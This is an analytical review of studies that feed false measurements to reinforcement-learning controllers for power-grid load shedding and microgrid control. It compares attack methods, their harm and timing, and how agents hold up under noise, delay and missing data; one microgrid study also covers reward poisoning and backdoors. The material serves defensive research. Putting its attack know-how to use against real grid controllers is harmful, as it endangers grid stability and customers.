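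Three of the methods are gradient-sign attacks, which change all the inputs a little. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, IFGSM takes several smaller steps, and MIFGSM adds momentum to IFGSM. With momentum, each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps, so the search is less likely to zigzag or get stuck.

The other two methods alter as few inputs as possible. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) calculates how strongly each input affects the agent's order at one chosen bus. It then changes the two most influential inputs and repeats both steps until the total change reaches a limit. Wan and colleagues added a version with momentum, MJSMA.

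The invented agent from the worked example shows the difference between the families. Its score was 0.30, with a slope of −30 for the present voltage and +20 for the previous one. To bring the score to zero, a gradient-sign attack has to change each reading by 0.006 p.u., a total of 0.012. An attack that alters only the more influential reading has to change it by 0.010. This total is smaller, but the one false reading is further from its true value and might be easier to notice.

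### Measuring the harm and the size of the change

Wan and colleagues used four measures to score each attack. One is the average reward per simulated emergency, which is always negative, and values further below zero are worse. For scale, in Huang and colleagues' example of a severe fault, their agent scored −1,272, while the relays scored −3,779 and failed to restore voltage in time.

The bad-recovery ratio measures how long voltage stays below the recovery criterion. Wan and colleagues do not say what they divide this time by, but it is presumably the length of the simulation. If their simulations lasted eight seconds, as Huang and colleagues' did, a ratio of 0.007 means less than a tenth of a second and 0.394 means just over three seconds.

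The score for the size of the false change is much harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues define it as the l1 norm of the change to the input, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the readings. Every attack on the undefended SAC agent scored 0.060. If the input held ten snapshots of seven measurements, the average change would be less than 0.001 p.u. per reading, around a tenth of the random noise that Huang and colleagues added to their agent's measurements in one test.

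However, Wan and colleagues call this score the "average modification of observation". The average may be over time steps, in which case the small figure stands. If it is over readings, the readings were off by about 0.06 p.u. on average, which is more than the gap between the criterion's last two levels, 0.90 and 0.95 p.u. An agent that receives 0.96 p.u. when the true voltage is 0.90 would reasonably shed nothing, and the same error would cause many relays to fail in the same way. The literal definition favours the small figure, which would make the result remarkable, whereas the large one would make the agent's failure a fairly ordinary response to bad measurements.

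The sum also mixes voltages with the fractions of load still connected, so a change of 0.06 could be 0.06 p.u. of voltage or a report that 94% of a bus's load is connected when all of it is. A utility could check a false load report against its own record of the load it had disconnected.

The last score is the average time needed to compute the false data at each step.

### Results against the SAC agent

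In the main test, the attacker knew the SAC agent's parameters. The table gives the average reward, that reward as a multiple of the loss without an attack, the bad-recovery ratio, and the computing time (presumably in seconds). RT stands for recovery-targeted.

| Attack | Average reward | Multiple of normal loss | Bad-recovery ratio | Time per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −2,301 | 1.0 | 0.007 | – |
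| FGSM | −5,778 | 2.5 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| IFGSM | −5,719 | 2.5 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| MIFGSM | −7,114 | 3.1 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| JSMA | −9,538 | 4.1 | 0.009 | 0.075 |
| MJSMA | −9,539 | 4.1 | 0.009 | 0.077 |
| RT-FGSM | −17,202 | 7.5 | 0.269 | 0.001 |
| RT-IFGSM | −27,158 | 11.8 | 0.394 | 0.003 |
| RT-MIFGSM | −22,988 | 10.0 | 0.369 | 0.003 |
| RT-JSMA | −23,471 | 10.2 | 0.362 | 0.077 |
| RT-MJSMA | −23,461 | 10.2 | 0.361 | 0.076 |

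Every attack had the same perturbation score, so the large differences in harm come from how the attacker chose the false data. Even the weakest recovery-targeted attack raised the bad-recovery ratio to about thirty times its level under any untargeted attack. This is the experiment's clearest result, and it doesn't depend on what the perturbation score measures, as long as Wan and colleagues calculated it the same way for every attack.

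Among the recovery-targeted attacks, the one-step method did the least harm. It relies on a single linear approximation of the agent, which becomes less accurate as the inputs move away from their true values. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), a review of attacks on machine learning in power grids, notes that this is why even an attacker with full knowledge of a model will not always succeed. Taking several steps made the attacks much more harmful, but adding momentum did not. RT-MIFGSM did less harm than RT-IFGSM, and the new RT-MJSMA performed almost exactly like RT-JSMA.

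The saliency attacks did nearly as much harm as the best gradient-sign attack, even though each targets the agent's order for a single bus. Losing the load cuts at one bus may have been enough to prevent recovery. The false data may also have affected the orders for the other two buses, because the same neural network produces all three.

The computing times matter because the RLGC agent makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. A gradient-sign attack uses 1% to 3% of that interval, while a saliency attack uses about three-quarters of it. Huang and colleagues' agent needed 0.13 seconds of computing for an eight-second simulation, or less than 0.002 seconds per decision. A real attacker would also need time to obtain the true measurements and replace them before they reached the agent, which Wan and colleagues did not count. On slower equipment, the saliency attacks might well arrive too late.

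Wan and colleagues' summary of these results doesn't fully match their table, though the differences don't change the overall finding. They write that the recovery-targeted attacks raised the bad-recovery ratio by an average of 35.78%, but the five ratios in the table average 0.351, which is 34.4 percentage points above the normal level. They also use "times" both for the increase in loss and for the ratio of the new loss to the normal one. Their statement that reward became about nine times lower refers to the increase, since the average loss under these attacks was 9.9 times the normal one. Their range of 1.5 to 3 times for the untargeted attacks is also an increase. But when they write that RT-IFGSM and RT-MJSMA lowered reward by more than ten times, they are using the ratio, and by that measure RT-JSMA also exceeded ten times.

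### How close the attacks came to disabling the agent

A bad-recovery ratio of 0.394 could be close to the worst possible result. If the test scenarios resembled Huang and colleagues', load shedding was necessary in only 48% of them. Suppose each simulation lasted eight seconds, the fault came after one second, and voltage stayed low until the end whenever load shedding was necessary. An agent that never shed load would then have a ratio of about 0.42.

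This estimate is rough because Wan and colleagues may have used a different mix of faults. They also stopped a simulation early if voltage at the observed buses had been below the required level for more than four seconds. Still, the estimate suggests that the strongest attack left the simulated grid about as badly off as it would have been with no emergency control. Running the same faults with load shedding switched off would have tested this directly, but Wan and colleagues don't report doing so.

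Early stopping also makes the severe attacks harder to rank by reward. The 1,000-point penalty applies at each step starting four seconds after the fault clears, so a failure that ends the simulation promptly can incur a smaller total penalty than one that develops later. The two measures of harm already rank one pair of attacks differently, since RT-JSMA produced a slightly worse reward than RT-MIFGSM but a slightly better recovery.

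The experiment also doesn't show how often slow voltage recovery on this grid would lead to wider failures. Wan and colleagues measured only voltage and reward, and they report no simulation in which generators or lines disconnected one after another. They write that an attack could lead to cascading failures or a widespread blackout, which is plausible in a severe emergency.

### Why untargeted attacks lowered the reward

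The untargeted attacks lowered the SAC agent's score by 3,417 to 7,237 points on average, but raised the bad-recovery ratio only from 0.007 to 0.009. They most likely made the agent shed load unnecessarily. A good agent sheds no load in most steps, because voltage is already recovering or has recovered. The SAC agent's cuts cannot go below zero, so an attack can change a decision to shed nothing only by making the agent shed load. Extra cuts raise voltage, so they would leave the bad-recovery ratio almost unchanged.

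This is an inference, since Wan and colleagues do not report how much load was shed, and it is hard to explain the size of the loss this way. Huang and colleagues give some load cuts both as percentages and in megawatts, which implies that buses 4, 7 and 18 together carried about 403 megawatts in a test at 120% of normal load. At 150 points per 100 megawatts, the agent would lose about 600 points by disconnecting all of it. The penalty for ordering a cut at a bus with no load left is three points, so even if the agent did this at all three buses in each of eighty decisions, it would lose only another 720. The total, about 1,300 points, is much less than the smallest loss in the table.

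The numbers would fit if the agent lost points for disconnected load at every step, not just the step when the load was disconnected. Keeping an extra 100 megawatts disconnected for four seconds would then lower the score by 6,000 points. Huang and colleagues define the load term as the amount shed at a given step. Wan and colleagues define it as the "total load shedding" at a bus at a given time, which could mean everything disconnected so far.

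Alternatively, voltage may have stayed low at buses that count towards the reward but not the recovery ratio. In that case, the ratio understates the harm the untargeted attacks did to the grid. A record of the megawatts shed under each attack would distinguish between these explanations.

Until then, the reward figures alone are weak evidence of danger to the grid. An attack that quadruples the agent's loss might have disconnected many customers needlessly, or much of the increase might come from how the reward counts the same load cuts. The recovery ratio is easier to relate to grid behavior, and by that measure only the recovery-targeted attacks did serious harm.

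### Missing comparisons

Wan and colleagues did not test random errors with the same perturbation score as the attacks. The untargeted attacks are a partial substitute, because they show that false data with that score can leave voltage recovery almost unaffected, even when an attacker chooses it to disrupt the agent. Random errors would probably also do less harm than the recovery-targeted attacks. But the untargeted attacks may mostly cause extra shedding, while random errors can push the agent toward either more or less shedding.

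The experiment also didn't test a conventional relay on the same false measurements. It therefore shows that a learned agent can fail under attack, but not that the agent is more vulnerable than the equipment it would replace. That comparison depends heavily on the true size of the changes. If each reading moved by less than 0.001 p.u., a relay would make a different decision only when the voltage was already almost exactly at its threshold, but if each moved by 0.06 p.u., the relay might do just as badly as the agent.

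The results also seem to come from one trained agent per algorithm, and two training runs of the same algorithm can produce agents with different weaknesses. The table gives only averages and does not show how much results varied between faults. Ordinary variation is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.009 and 0.269, but the much smaller differences among the iterative recovery-targeted attacks could easily change with another agent.

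It is also uncertain whether the false data could exist on a real grid. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* describes a measure that would help, the share of cases in which no false data can mislead a model while satisfying the electrical equations and passing the operator's checks. Wan and colleagues did not report a measure of this kind. On a larger grid with more measurements, the equations would rule out more combinations of values, but an attacker would also have more inputs to alter, and it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

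### Using one agent to attack another

Utilities are unlikely to publish an emergency controller's parameters, so a white-box attack probably requires an insider or a serious breach. The attack is still useful as a worst case. To see what an attacker could do with less knowledge, Wan and colleagues computed false data on the SAC agent and used it against the DQN and PPO agents.

These transfer attacks lowered the DQN agent's reward by an average of 8.46 times and raised its bad-recovery ratio by 27.25 percentage points. For the PPO agent, the figures were 3.71 times and 14.98 points. Given the two uses of "times", the DQN agent's loss under attack may have been 8.46 or 9.46 times its normal loss. The white-box attacks on the SAC agent raised the bad-recovery ratio by an average of 34.4 points. The rise was about four-fifths as large for the DQN agent and a little under half as large for the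 PPO agent, although the attacker never used either agent's parameters.

Wan and colleagues also looked at one simulated emergency in detail and found that the transferred false data affected the DQN agent less than a white-box attack did. They do not give full white-box results for the DQN and PPO agents, so it is hard to tell whether the PPO agent did better because the attack transferred poorly or because that agent was more robust.

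They conclude that attacks transfer better from agents with continuous actions, such as SAC, to agents with discrete actions, such as DQN, than in the opposite direction. The experiment cannot support this, because all the false data came from the SAC agent. To test the opposite direction, they would have had to compute false data on the DQN agent and use it against SAC or PPO. They found only that false data from the SAC agent did more harm to one DQN agent than to one PPO agent.

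The type of action may still explain part of that difference. False data that slightly shift a PPO agent's output might reduce its cut at a bus from 30% of the load to 20%, which might still be enough. A DQN agent chooses between cutting 20% and cutting nothing, so an equally slight shift can cancel the cut. Testing this would require several agents of each kind, because the two agents also differ in their learning algorithms.

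The saliency attacks transferred better than the gradient-sign attacks. Wan and colleagues put the average difference in lost reward at 2.692, apparently again in multiples of the normal loss. This may be because a saliency attack concentrates on the most influential readings. Any competent agent has to rely heavily on the latest voltages, so false values there are likely to affect all agents. A gradient-sign attack also depends on many small slopes that may be peculiar to one agent. The saliency attacks' advantage may not hold for other tasks. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* reports that in another power-grid study, attacks that limited the largest change to any single input transferred better than attacks that limited the total change.

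The attacker in these tests still knew a lot. The SAC agent had trained on the same simulated grid as its targets, with the same inputs and goal, so it isn't surprising that all three agents developed similar weaknesses. A real attacker would have to train a substitute on an imperfect model of the utility's grid. Model errors weakened model predictive control in Huang and colleagues' tests, but Wan and colleagues did not test whether such errors would also weaken a transferred attack. This may be the most important missing test for judging the risk from outsiders.

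### Follow-up work

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the experiment. The simulator is open-source, and Wan and colleagues took their learning algorithms from Stable Baselines, a public library, so the main obstacle is probably a lack of interest. In August 2023, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* surveyed attacks on machine learning across power generation, transmission, distribution and consumption. For emergency control, its overview lists only Wan and colleagues' study.

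Later studies examine similar questions for other control tasks. *Black-box adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning-based proportional-integral-derivative controllers* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers load frequency control, the continuous adjustment of generators to keep frequency near its nominal value. A conference paper from November 2025, *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control*, tests a DQN agent that stabilises voltage and frequency on a microgrid, a small grid that can operate on its own. Neither repeats the load-shedding experiment, so the 2022 figures still come from a single team's simulations.

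## Tests of learned load shedding under random noise, delay and unseen faults

Emergency-control agents mostly did well when their developers tested them with noisy, missing and late measurements, inaccurate grid models, and faults that did not occur in training. None of these tests included an adversary, and an agent that passes them can still fail under the attacks Wan and colleagues tried. An attacker's errors all push the agent's decision the same way instead of partly cancelling across its many inputs, as random errors do.

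### Noisy measurements

Huang and colleagues ran their broadest noise test on dynamic braking, a different kind of emergency control. During a fault, generators cannot deliver all their power, so they speed up, and some may fall out of step with the rest. A dynamic brake is a large resistor that briefly absorbs the surplus power.

The test grid had four generators in two areas. The agent received each generator's speed and rotor angle in the last four snapshots, 32 numbers in all, and decided ten times a second whether a 400-megawatt brake should be on or off. All its training faults hit bus 3 and lasted between 0.581 and 0.585 seconds, close to the 0.583 seconds that the grid could survive without a brake. Huang and colleagues then tested the agent in 220 scenarios with different loads and power flows, faults at any of ten buses, and fault durations from 0.3 to 0.7 seconds, and the grid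 remained stable. When they added random errors with a mean of zero and a size of 1% to the observations, the agent still did better than an older, table-based learning method in every scenario.

The 220 scenarios were probably an easier test than their number suggests. If the fault durations were spread evenly, only about 64 faults exceeded the 0.583-second limit. That limit varies with the fault's location and the load, so the number of scenarios that required a brake could be higher or lower. Huang and colleagues don't report how much worse the agent did with noise than without it.

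For UVLS, they report testing noise in only one emergency, the severe fault at bus 3 with load at 120% of normal, and write that 1% noise did not affect the agent's decisions. The comparison with relays and MPC across 960 scenarios apparently used exact measurements.

For voltages, 1% is a fairly demanding level of noise. A grid-wide controller would probably rely on phasor measurement units, which are fast, synchronised instruments. *State-Derivative Feedback Control for Damping Low-Frequency Oscillations in Bulk Power Systems* (2025) uses their accuracy limits and treats an angle error of 0.573 degrees as three standard deviations. Engineers represent an alternating voltage as an arrow, and turning the arrow by that angle moves its tip by 1% of the arrow's length. If 1% is the standard deviation of Huang and colleagues' noise, it is about three times what such an instrument should produce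 in steady conditions. Real errors may be larger just after a fault, when voltage is changing quickly.

Real errors can also persist. A faulty sensor could put the same wrong value into all ten snapshots that the UVLS agent receives, whereas independent noise partly averages out. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) uses a more realistic model to test agents that help operators relieve overloaded lines. In this model, a fifth of new faults set a reading to zero and the rest multiply it by a random factor. A fault lasts six steps on average, which is half an hour in that task. A version with shorter steps would suit load shedding, but nobody appears to have published one.

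### Inaccurate grid models and unfamiliar faults

Even when its measurements are accurate, an agent can face a grid that behaves differently from the simulator it trained on, which may be a harder test than noise. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to relieve overloads on a local grid. With an accurate grid model, the controller reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9%, and measurement noise barely changed that result. Errors in the grid model did more harm, although the controller still removed most of the violations.

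For UVLS, Huang and colleagues raised two motor parameters by 10%: the voltage below which an air conditioner stalls, and how long voltage must stay that low before it does. These changes partly offset each other, because a higher stall voltage makes stalling more likely while a longer stall time makes it less likely. Load shedding was required in 229 of 480 scenarios with the original values and in 233 of 480 with the altered ones. Raising the stall voltage while shortening the stall time would have been a harsher test.

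The agent's higher win rate against MPC after the change only compares the two controllers. Huang and colleagues would have needed to report the agent's own reward or recovery rate for each set of parameters to show how well it tolerated the change.

The evidence on unfamiliar faults is broader. Huang and colleagues trained their UVLS agent on faults at three buses and tested it on faults at thirty. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses six fault locations in training and 33 in testing, on a 300-bus system where the agent can shed load at 34 buses. On the 39-bus system, the agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency LoadShedding of Power Systems* restored voltage after a fault at a bus that had no faults in training.

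*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Voltage Stability Control* (2022) covers slower emergencies, which develop over minutes. In one set of load and disturbance scenarios the agent had not trained on, conventional load shedding disconnected 259.4% more load than the agent did.

These results suggest that agents learn something general about how voltage recovers, instead of memorising a response to each training fault. But success on new faults is weak evidence of how an agent will respond to false data. A short circuit at a new bus still produces measurements that obey the same physical laws as those in training, while false data can combine readings in ways that no fault would produce.

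### Missing measurements

Justin and Paternain tested learned UFLS on the 68-bus system with data missing from a quarter of the buses. The missing data affected the classifier that predicts whether the agent has shed enough load, so shedding might stop too early or continue too long.

They compared five types of classifier. The table shows the percentage of initially unsafe cases that each one judged safe after load shedding, with complete and with missing data, and the percentage that were safe in a full simulation.

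| Classifier | Judged safe, complete data | Judged safe, missing data | Safe in simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 86.4 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| Support vector machine | 85.4 | 99.0 | 83.6 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 86.4 | 92.4 | 91.2 |
| Convolutional network | 82.0 | 53.7 | 76.0 |
| Graph network | 88.5 | 88.2 | 89.6 |

With missing data, the support vector machine classified almost every case as safe, although only 83.6% were safe in simulation. A controller that relied on it would sometimes stop shedding while the grid was still in danger. The convolutional network misclassified safe cases as unsafe, which would have caused unnecessary shedding. It had been the most accurate of the five classifiers on complete data, at 98.41%, so accuracy on complete data did not reliably indicate how well a classifier would handle missing data.

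The graph network's result changed by only 0.3 percentage points, and Justin and Paternain conclude that missing data do not affect it. The change may be small simply because this classifier uses just twelve numbers, built from data at one chosen bus and at buses no more than two lines away. Gaps anywhere else on the grid cannot change its output, and Justin and Paternain don't say which buses lost their data.

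The simulation figures are identical to those from the earlier test with complete data. The experiment therefore measures how missing data change the classifiers' classifications, but not how much load the agent would shed, or how often the grid would end up safe, if those classifications controlled the shedding.

### Late measurements

*Multi-objective deep reinforcement learning for frequency emergency control* reports reliable performance on the 39-bus system with communication delays of up to 0.8 seconds. The agent also handled new fault locations and loads between 90% and 110% of normal, a narrower range than the 80% to 120% in Huang and colleagues' UVLS tests.

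A delay of 0.8 seconds is long for a frequency emergency. In the earlier example of a 10% shortfall in generation, frequency reaches the 59.5-hertz limit after about 0.83 seconds, so the agent would receive its first measurement of the fall just before that. With half the inertia, frequency would cross the limit before the measurement arrived. An agent that tolerates the delay on one benchmark could therefore fail on a grid with less inertia or after a larger loss of generation.

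The result doesn't carry over to UVLS either. With the same delay, the first two deadlines in the recovery criterion would pass before the agent received any post-fault measurement. The agent might still prevent a collapse, since Otomega and Van Cutsem's rule-based controllers did so in a simulated grid with delays of up to one second. Huang and colleagues report no delay test.

Late measurements are also less misleading than false ones because they show the grid's actual state a moment earlier. The agent responds to a real event, but too late.

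### Load shedding against instability attacks

Tackett, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids*, studied load shedding as a defence against instability attacks. In this type of cyberattack, the attacker reads a value at one point in the grid and uses it to drive something at another, creating a feedback loop that makes oscillations grow. Disconnecting the right load can break the loop. In one pair of simulations on a 14-bus grid, disconnecting the load at bus 6 stopped one attack but made the other worse.

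Tackett and colleagues trained a classifier, not a reinforcement-learning agent, to predict from ten seconds of grid-wide measurements whether disconnecting a given load would restore stability. In 2,561 test cases, about 23% of the possible cuts would have done so. They set the classifier to be cautious, and it found 68% of those cuts. Of the cuts it recommended, 95% were correct.

Tackett and colleagues simulated attacks that changed how the grid behaved, but the classifier always received true measurements, so they did not test it against false inputs. They acknowledge this weakness. They consider large-scale falsification of sensors impractical on a large grid and leave the effect of a single false sensor to future work. That test would be valuable because they assume that the attacker has compromised at least two points in the grid and that the defender doesn't know which. An attacker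 with that much access might well be able to falsify a measurement too.

### Why chosen errors do more harm than random ones

Suppose an agent sheds load when a score is positive, and the score is a weighted sum of *n* inputs with weights w₁ to wₙ. If every input is wrong by ε, the score shifts by:

chosen errors: ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

random errors, typically: ε · √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

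The advantage of chosen errors over random errors is greatest, a factor of √n, when all the weights are the same size, and is small when one weight is much larger than the rest.

For example, an agent with 110 inputs, as in the UVLS benchmark, might have ten weights of size 5 and a hundred of size 0.5. The sizes add up to 100, and the square root of the sum of their squares is about 16.6. With ε = 0.01, chosen errors can shift the score by 1.00, while random errors typically shift it by about 0.17.

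Now suppose the score is 0.5, so the agent should shed load. An attacker can prevent the shedding with errors just above 0.005. Random errors of 0.01, twice as large, would prevent it only if their combined effect worked against shedding and reached three times its typical size, which happens about once in 800 decisions. An eight-second simulation contains only 80 decisions, so the random errors would probably have no visible effect.

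Random errors also do less harm over time than an attack. If a random error cancels a load cut, new measurements arrive 0.1 seconds later and the agent will often order the cut then, but an attacker can cancel it again at every step.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this kind of sum to explain why tiny changes fool image classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a related result for the overall size of an error, measured as a distance. To change the decision of a linear classifier with *d* inputs, an error in a random direction typically has to be about √d times as large as the smallest deliberately chosen error that would change it. This is also approximately true when the boundary between decisions is only slightly curved.

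Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can change a *d*-dimensional input only along *m* random directions. This attacker needs an error about √(d/m) times as large as an attacker with full control does. With 11 directions out of 110, the error must be about 3.2 times as large, so even limited control can be much more dangerous than noise.

The advantage of chosen noise over random noise grows with the number of inputs. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a linear example with 2,500 inputs, in which the classifier tolerated random noise at least 15 times as large as chosen noise. The gap should be smaller for a load-shedding agent, which has far fewer inputs than most image classifiers. It would shrink further if the attacker had to keep the false data physically consistent.

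Neural networks aren't linear, so these formulas are only a rough guide to a trained agent. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that image classifiers behave nonlinearly even very close to an input, and more so in the direction of an attack than in random directions. This undermines the linear explanation of why attacks work, but the worst error within a given limit is still always at least as harmful as a random one within that limit.

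It is therefore unsurprising that Huang and colleagues' agent withstood 1% noise while Wan and colleagues' agents failed under attack. The two teams trained different agents, and neither tested the same agent under both conditions, so their results cannot show how much more harmful attacks are than random noise for load shedding.

### How much a passed noise test proves

A noise test can show that an agent tolerates ordinary measurement errors, which occur in every emergency, with or without an attack. How much it proves depends on the number of trials. If an agent passes *N* random, independent trials without a failure, its failure rate under those conditions is probably below about 3/N, at 95% confidence. If the dynamic-braking agent passed all of its noise tests, and about 64 of them required the brake, it could still fail in almost 5% of such cases. This estimate is rough because Huang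 and colleagues did not choose their scenarios purely at random. The UVLS noise test used a single trial, which is too few to rule out even a high failure rate.

Testing with independent noise can also miss ordinary faults that affect many readings at once. If a calibration error adds the same ε to every input, the linear score shifts by ε times the sum of the signed weights. The error may barely affect an agent that responds mainly to voltage trends, because it cancels when the agent subtracts one reading from another. But if most of the weights have the same sign, the error can do nearly as much harm as an attack.

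More noise trials would give a better estimate of how often random errors cause failures, but they are a very inefficient way to find the worst error. Training on noise has a similar limitation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. A network trained with each pixel randomly made lighter or darker, by the same amount as in the attack, still misclassified 86.2%. When the size of the random changes varied up to that amount, the figure was 90.4%.

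## Attack experiments on other grid controllers and on stability classifiers

Researchers have also attacked learned controllers for less urgent tasks than emergency load shedding, and neural networks that predict whether a grid's voltage is about to collapse. False data chosen by an attacker usually did far more harm than random errors of similar size. The experiments gave conflicting results on whether learned controllers are more fragile than conventional ones. None of them involved an agent that sheds load after a fault, so the results apply only partly to emergency load shedding.

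### Voltage regulation under a query attack

Chen and colleagues tested their attacker, who can query an agent but doesn't know its parameters, on agents that regulate voltage. These agents set the output of generators, inverters and batteries to keep voltages and line flows within limits and waste little energy. This routine control runs all day and, unlike emergency voltage control, doesn't deal with faults and stalling motors. They tested the attacker on a 6-bus grid with synthetic load profiles and on the 39-bus system with real-world data.

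For each grid, they trained one agent with PPO and another with a related algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C). They also tested an MPC controller that used a simplified linear model of the grid. The attacker could change the inputs by up to 0.05 on a normalised scale, and the random errors had the same overall size. The table gives the average reward over 200 tests; more negative values are worse.

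| Grid and controller | No attack | Random errors | Query attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6-bus, MPC | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 6-bus, PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 6-bus, A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 39-bus, MPC | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| 39-bus, PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| 39-bus, A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

Random errors raised the A2C agent's loss on the 39-bus system to 1.6 times the normal level, while the attack raised it to 5.8 times. Nobody has published this comparison for a load-shedding agent, so this result is the best available evidence that an agent can tolerate noise and still fail under an attack of the same size.

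The PPO results are harder to interpret. On the 6-bus grid, random input errors did about half as much harm as the attack, so that agent was fragile even without an adversary. On the 39-bus system, random errors improved the agent's average reward, so it had probably not learned its task well. It also had twice the loss of the other two controllers before any attack. Poor training may explain some of its collapse under attack.

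The MPC controller lost almost nothing on the smaller grid, but its loss rose by a factor of 1.7 on the larger one. It checks each action against a model of the grid's limits, which may be why small input errors rarely led to a very bad action. This result is of little use to utilities choosing how to shed load, because MPC is too slow for that job and the equipment in service is a relay.

Chen and colleagues also tried to overload one particular line, so their attack, like Wan and colleagues' recovery-targeted attack, aimed at a specific physical outcome. On the 6-bus grid, false data led the PPO agent to charge a battery during peak demand, and the line stayed overloaded for more than 8 hours out of 24. The average flow across all tests was slightly below the line's limit under every controller. The margin was two to three times as large under MPC as under the agents. Chen and colleagues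 do not give the margin without an attack, so it is unclear how much the false data reduced it.

The last target was a variant of DQN that reconfigures a grid by switching lines and splitting buses. Random errors lowered its average reward from 202 to 169, and the attack lowered it to 42. The agent's estimated values for its best actions were very close together, which made its choice easy to change.

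A DQN agent for load shedding may have the same weakness. It estimates the value of doing nothing by assuming that it will act optimally from the next step on, including by shedding load 0.1 seconds later. Its estimates for shedding now and for doing nothing therefore differ by little more than the reward lost in a 0.1-second delay, which is often small. An attacker can delay shedding for much longer by reversing this close decision at every step.

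### Too many queries for a live emergency

Chen and colleagues' method takes two queries per input for each step of the search. Attacking a single decision by Huang and colleagues' UVLS agent would take 220 queries with one step and 2,200 with ten. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the attack averaged up to half a second per decision, on agents whose input counts they do not report. That delay hardly matters in voltage regulation, but an emergency agent makes five decisions in that time.

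Huang and colleagues' agent needs about 0.0016 seconds of computing per decision, so the 220 queries needed for one gradient estimate would take 0.36 seconds if run in sequence, more than three times the 0.1-second interval between decisions. An attacker with a private copy of the agent could run the queries in parallel and finish in time. Without a copy, the attacker would have to query the live controller once per interval, and the estimate would take 22 seconds, by which time the emergency would be over. The trial inputs would also change how much load the agent shed.

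Seeing the agent's orders would not be enough either. A DQN agent's order stays the same under most tiny changes to its input, so an attacker who compared orders would usually measure a slope of zero. For agents with a fixed list of actions, Chen and colleagues instead measure the change in the probabilities the agent assigns to them, but a load-shedding controller does not need to transmit those probabilities.

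A query attack on emergency control is therefore realistic mainly for someone who has a working copy of the agent. That person could also do the slow computation in advance, by using the copy to train a substitute and computing the false data on the substitute. Wan and colleagues' transfer tests suggest that this could work.

### Microgrid controllers

*Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control*, the 2025 study from a US national laboratory, tests a wider range of attacks on a DQN agent that stabilises a microgrid. The simulated attackers falsified the agent's measurements, impersonated data sources and interfered with its commands. They also poisoned its rewards and used backdoors, which are hidden responses triggered by a particular input.

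Subtle manipulations that depended on the microgrid's state significantly degraded control, and conventional monitoring did not detect them. Very large sensor errors left the agent without usable information about the microgrid, but operators could notice them more easily. The most severe attacks disrupted several channels at once and temporarily destabilized voltage and frequency.

The subtle false measurements are the most relevant to load shedding, and their effect agrees with Wan and colleagues' findings. Attacks on commands are a poor test of learned controllers in particular, because an attacker who can block an order to shed load can just as easily defeat a relay scheme that depends on such orders. Large errors are easy to notice, but this helps less in a voltage emergency, when an operator has only seconds to react.

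In *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, Shereen, Kazari and Dán reached the opposite conclusion from Chen and colleagues about learned and conventional controllers. They simulated a microgrid with four generators, each with its own agent for restoring voltage to its nominal value. They trained one set of agents with PPO and another with A2C, and compared them with two model-based controllers, one using measurements from neighbouring generators and the other using only local measurements.

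Shereen and colleagues trained one attacker against each controller and then tested every attacker on every controller. Each attacker was itself a reinforcement-learning agent, trained to push voltages as far from nominal as possible by falsifying each voltage by up to 0.1 p.u. and each frequency by up to 0.01 p.u. The table gives the largest voltage deviation in p.u., averaged over the generators and test runs.

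| Controller | Attacker trained on this controller | Most harmful attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-based, with neighbours' data | 0.166 | 0.169 |
| Model-based, local data only | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| A2C agents | 0.068 | 0.089 |
| PPO agents | 0.048 | 0.066 |

The learned controllers held voltage much closer to nominal than the model-based ones. However, attackers trained on a model-based controller harmed the PPO agents more than attackers trained on the learned controllers did, so the latter had not found the worst false data. Shereen and colleagues suggest that the agents' partly random behaviour made it harder to learn how to attack them. If so, some of the agents' apparent robustness comes from weak attacks, and a better attacker might narrow the gap between the learned and model-based controllers.

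Random errors did more harm to the model-based controller that used neighbours' data than the trained attacks did to the learned controllers. These errors were always positive, between zero and the limit, so they acted partly like a constant offset. A controller that steers the reported voltage towards nominal will hold the real voltage too low if the reports are consistently too high. Errors with a mean of zero would probably have done less harm.

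Differences between the conventional controllers may explain the conflict with Chen and colleagues' result. Their controller optimised its actions within the limits of a grid model, while the microgrid controllers responded directly to differences between reported and nominal voltage. An under-voltage relay does neither, and it ignores any error that does not carry the reading across its threshold. Neither study therefore shows whether a load-shedding agent would be easier to fool than a relay.

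Falsifying the measurements of two of the four generators did almost as much harm as falsifying all of them. This probably matters for load shedding, because an attacker may not need to falsify all the readings that a load-shedding agent uses. Nobody has measured how many would be enough.

### False data that outlast the attack

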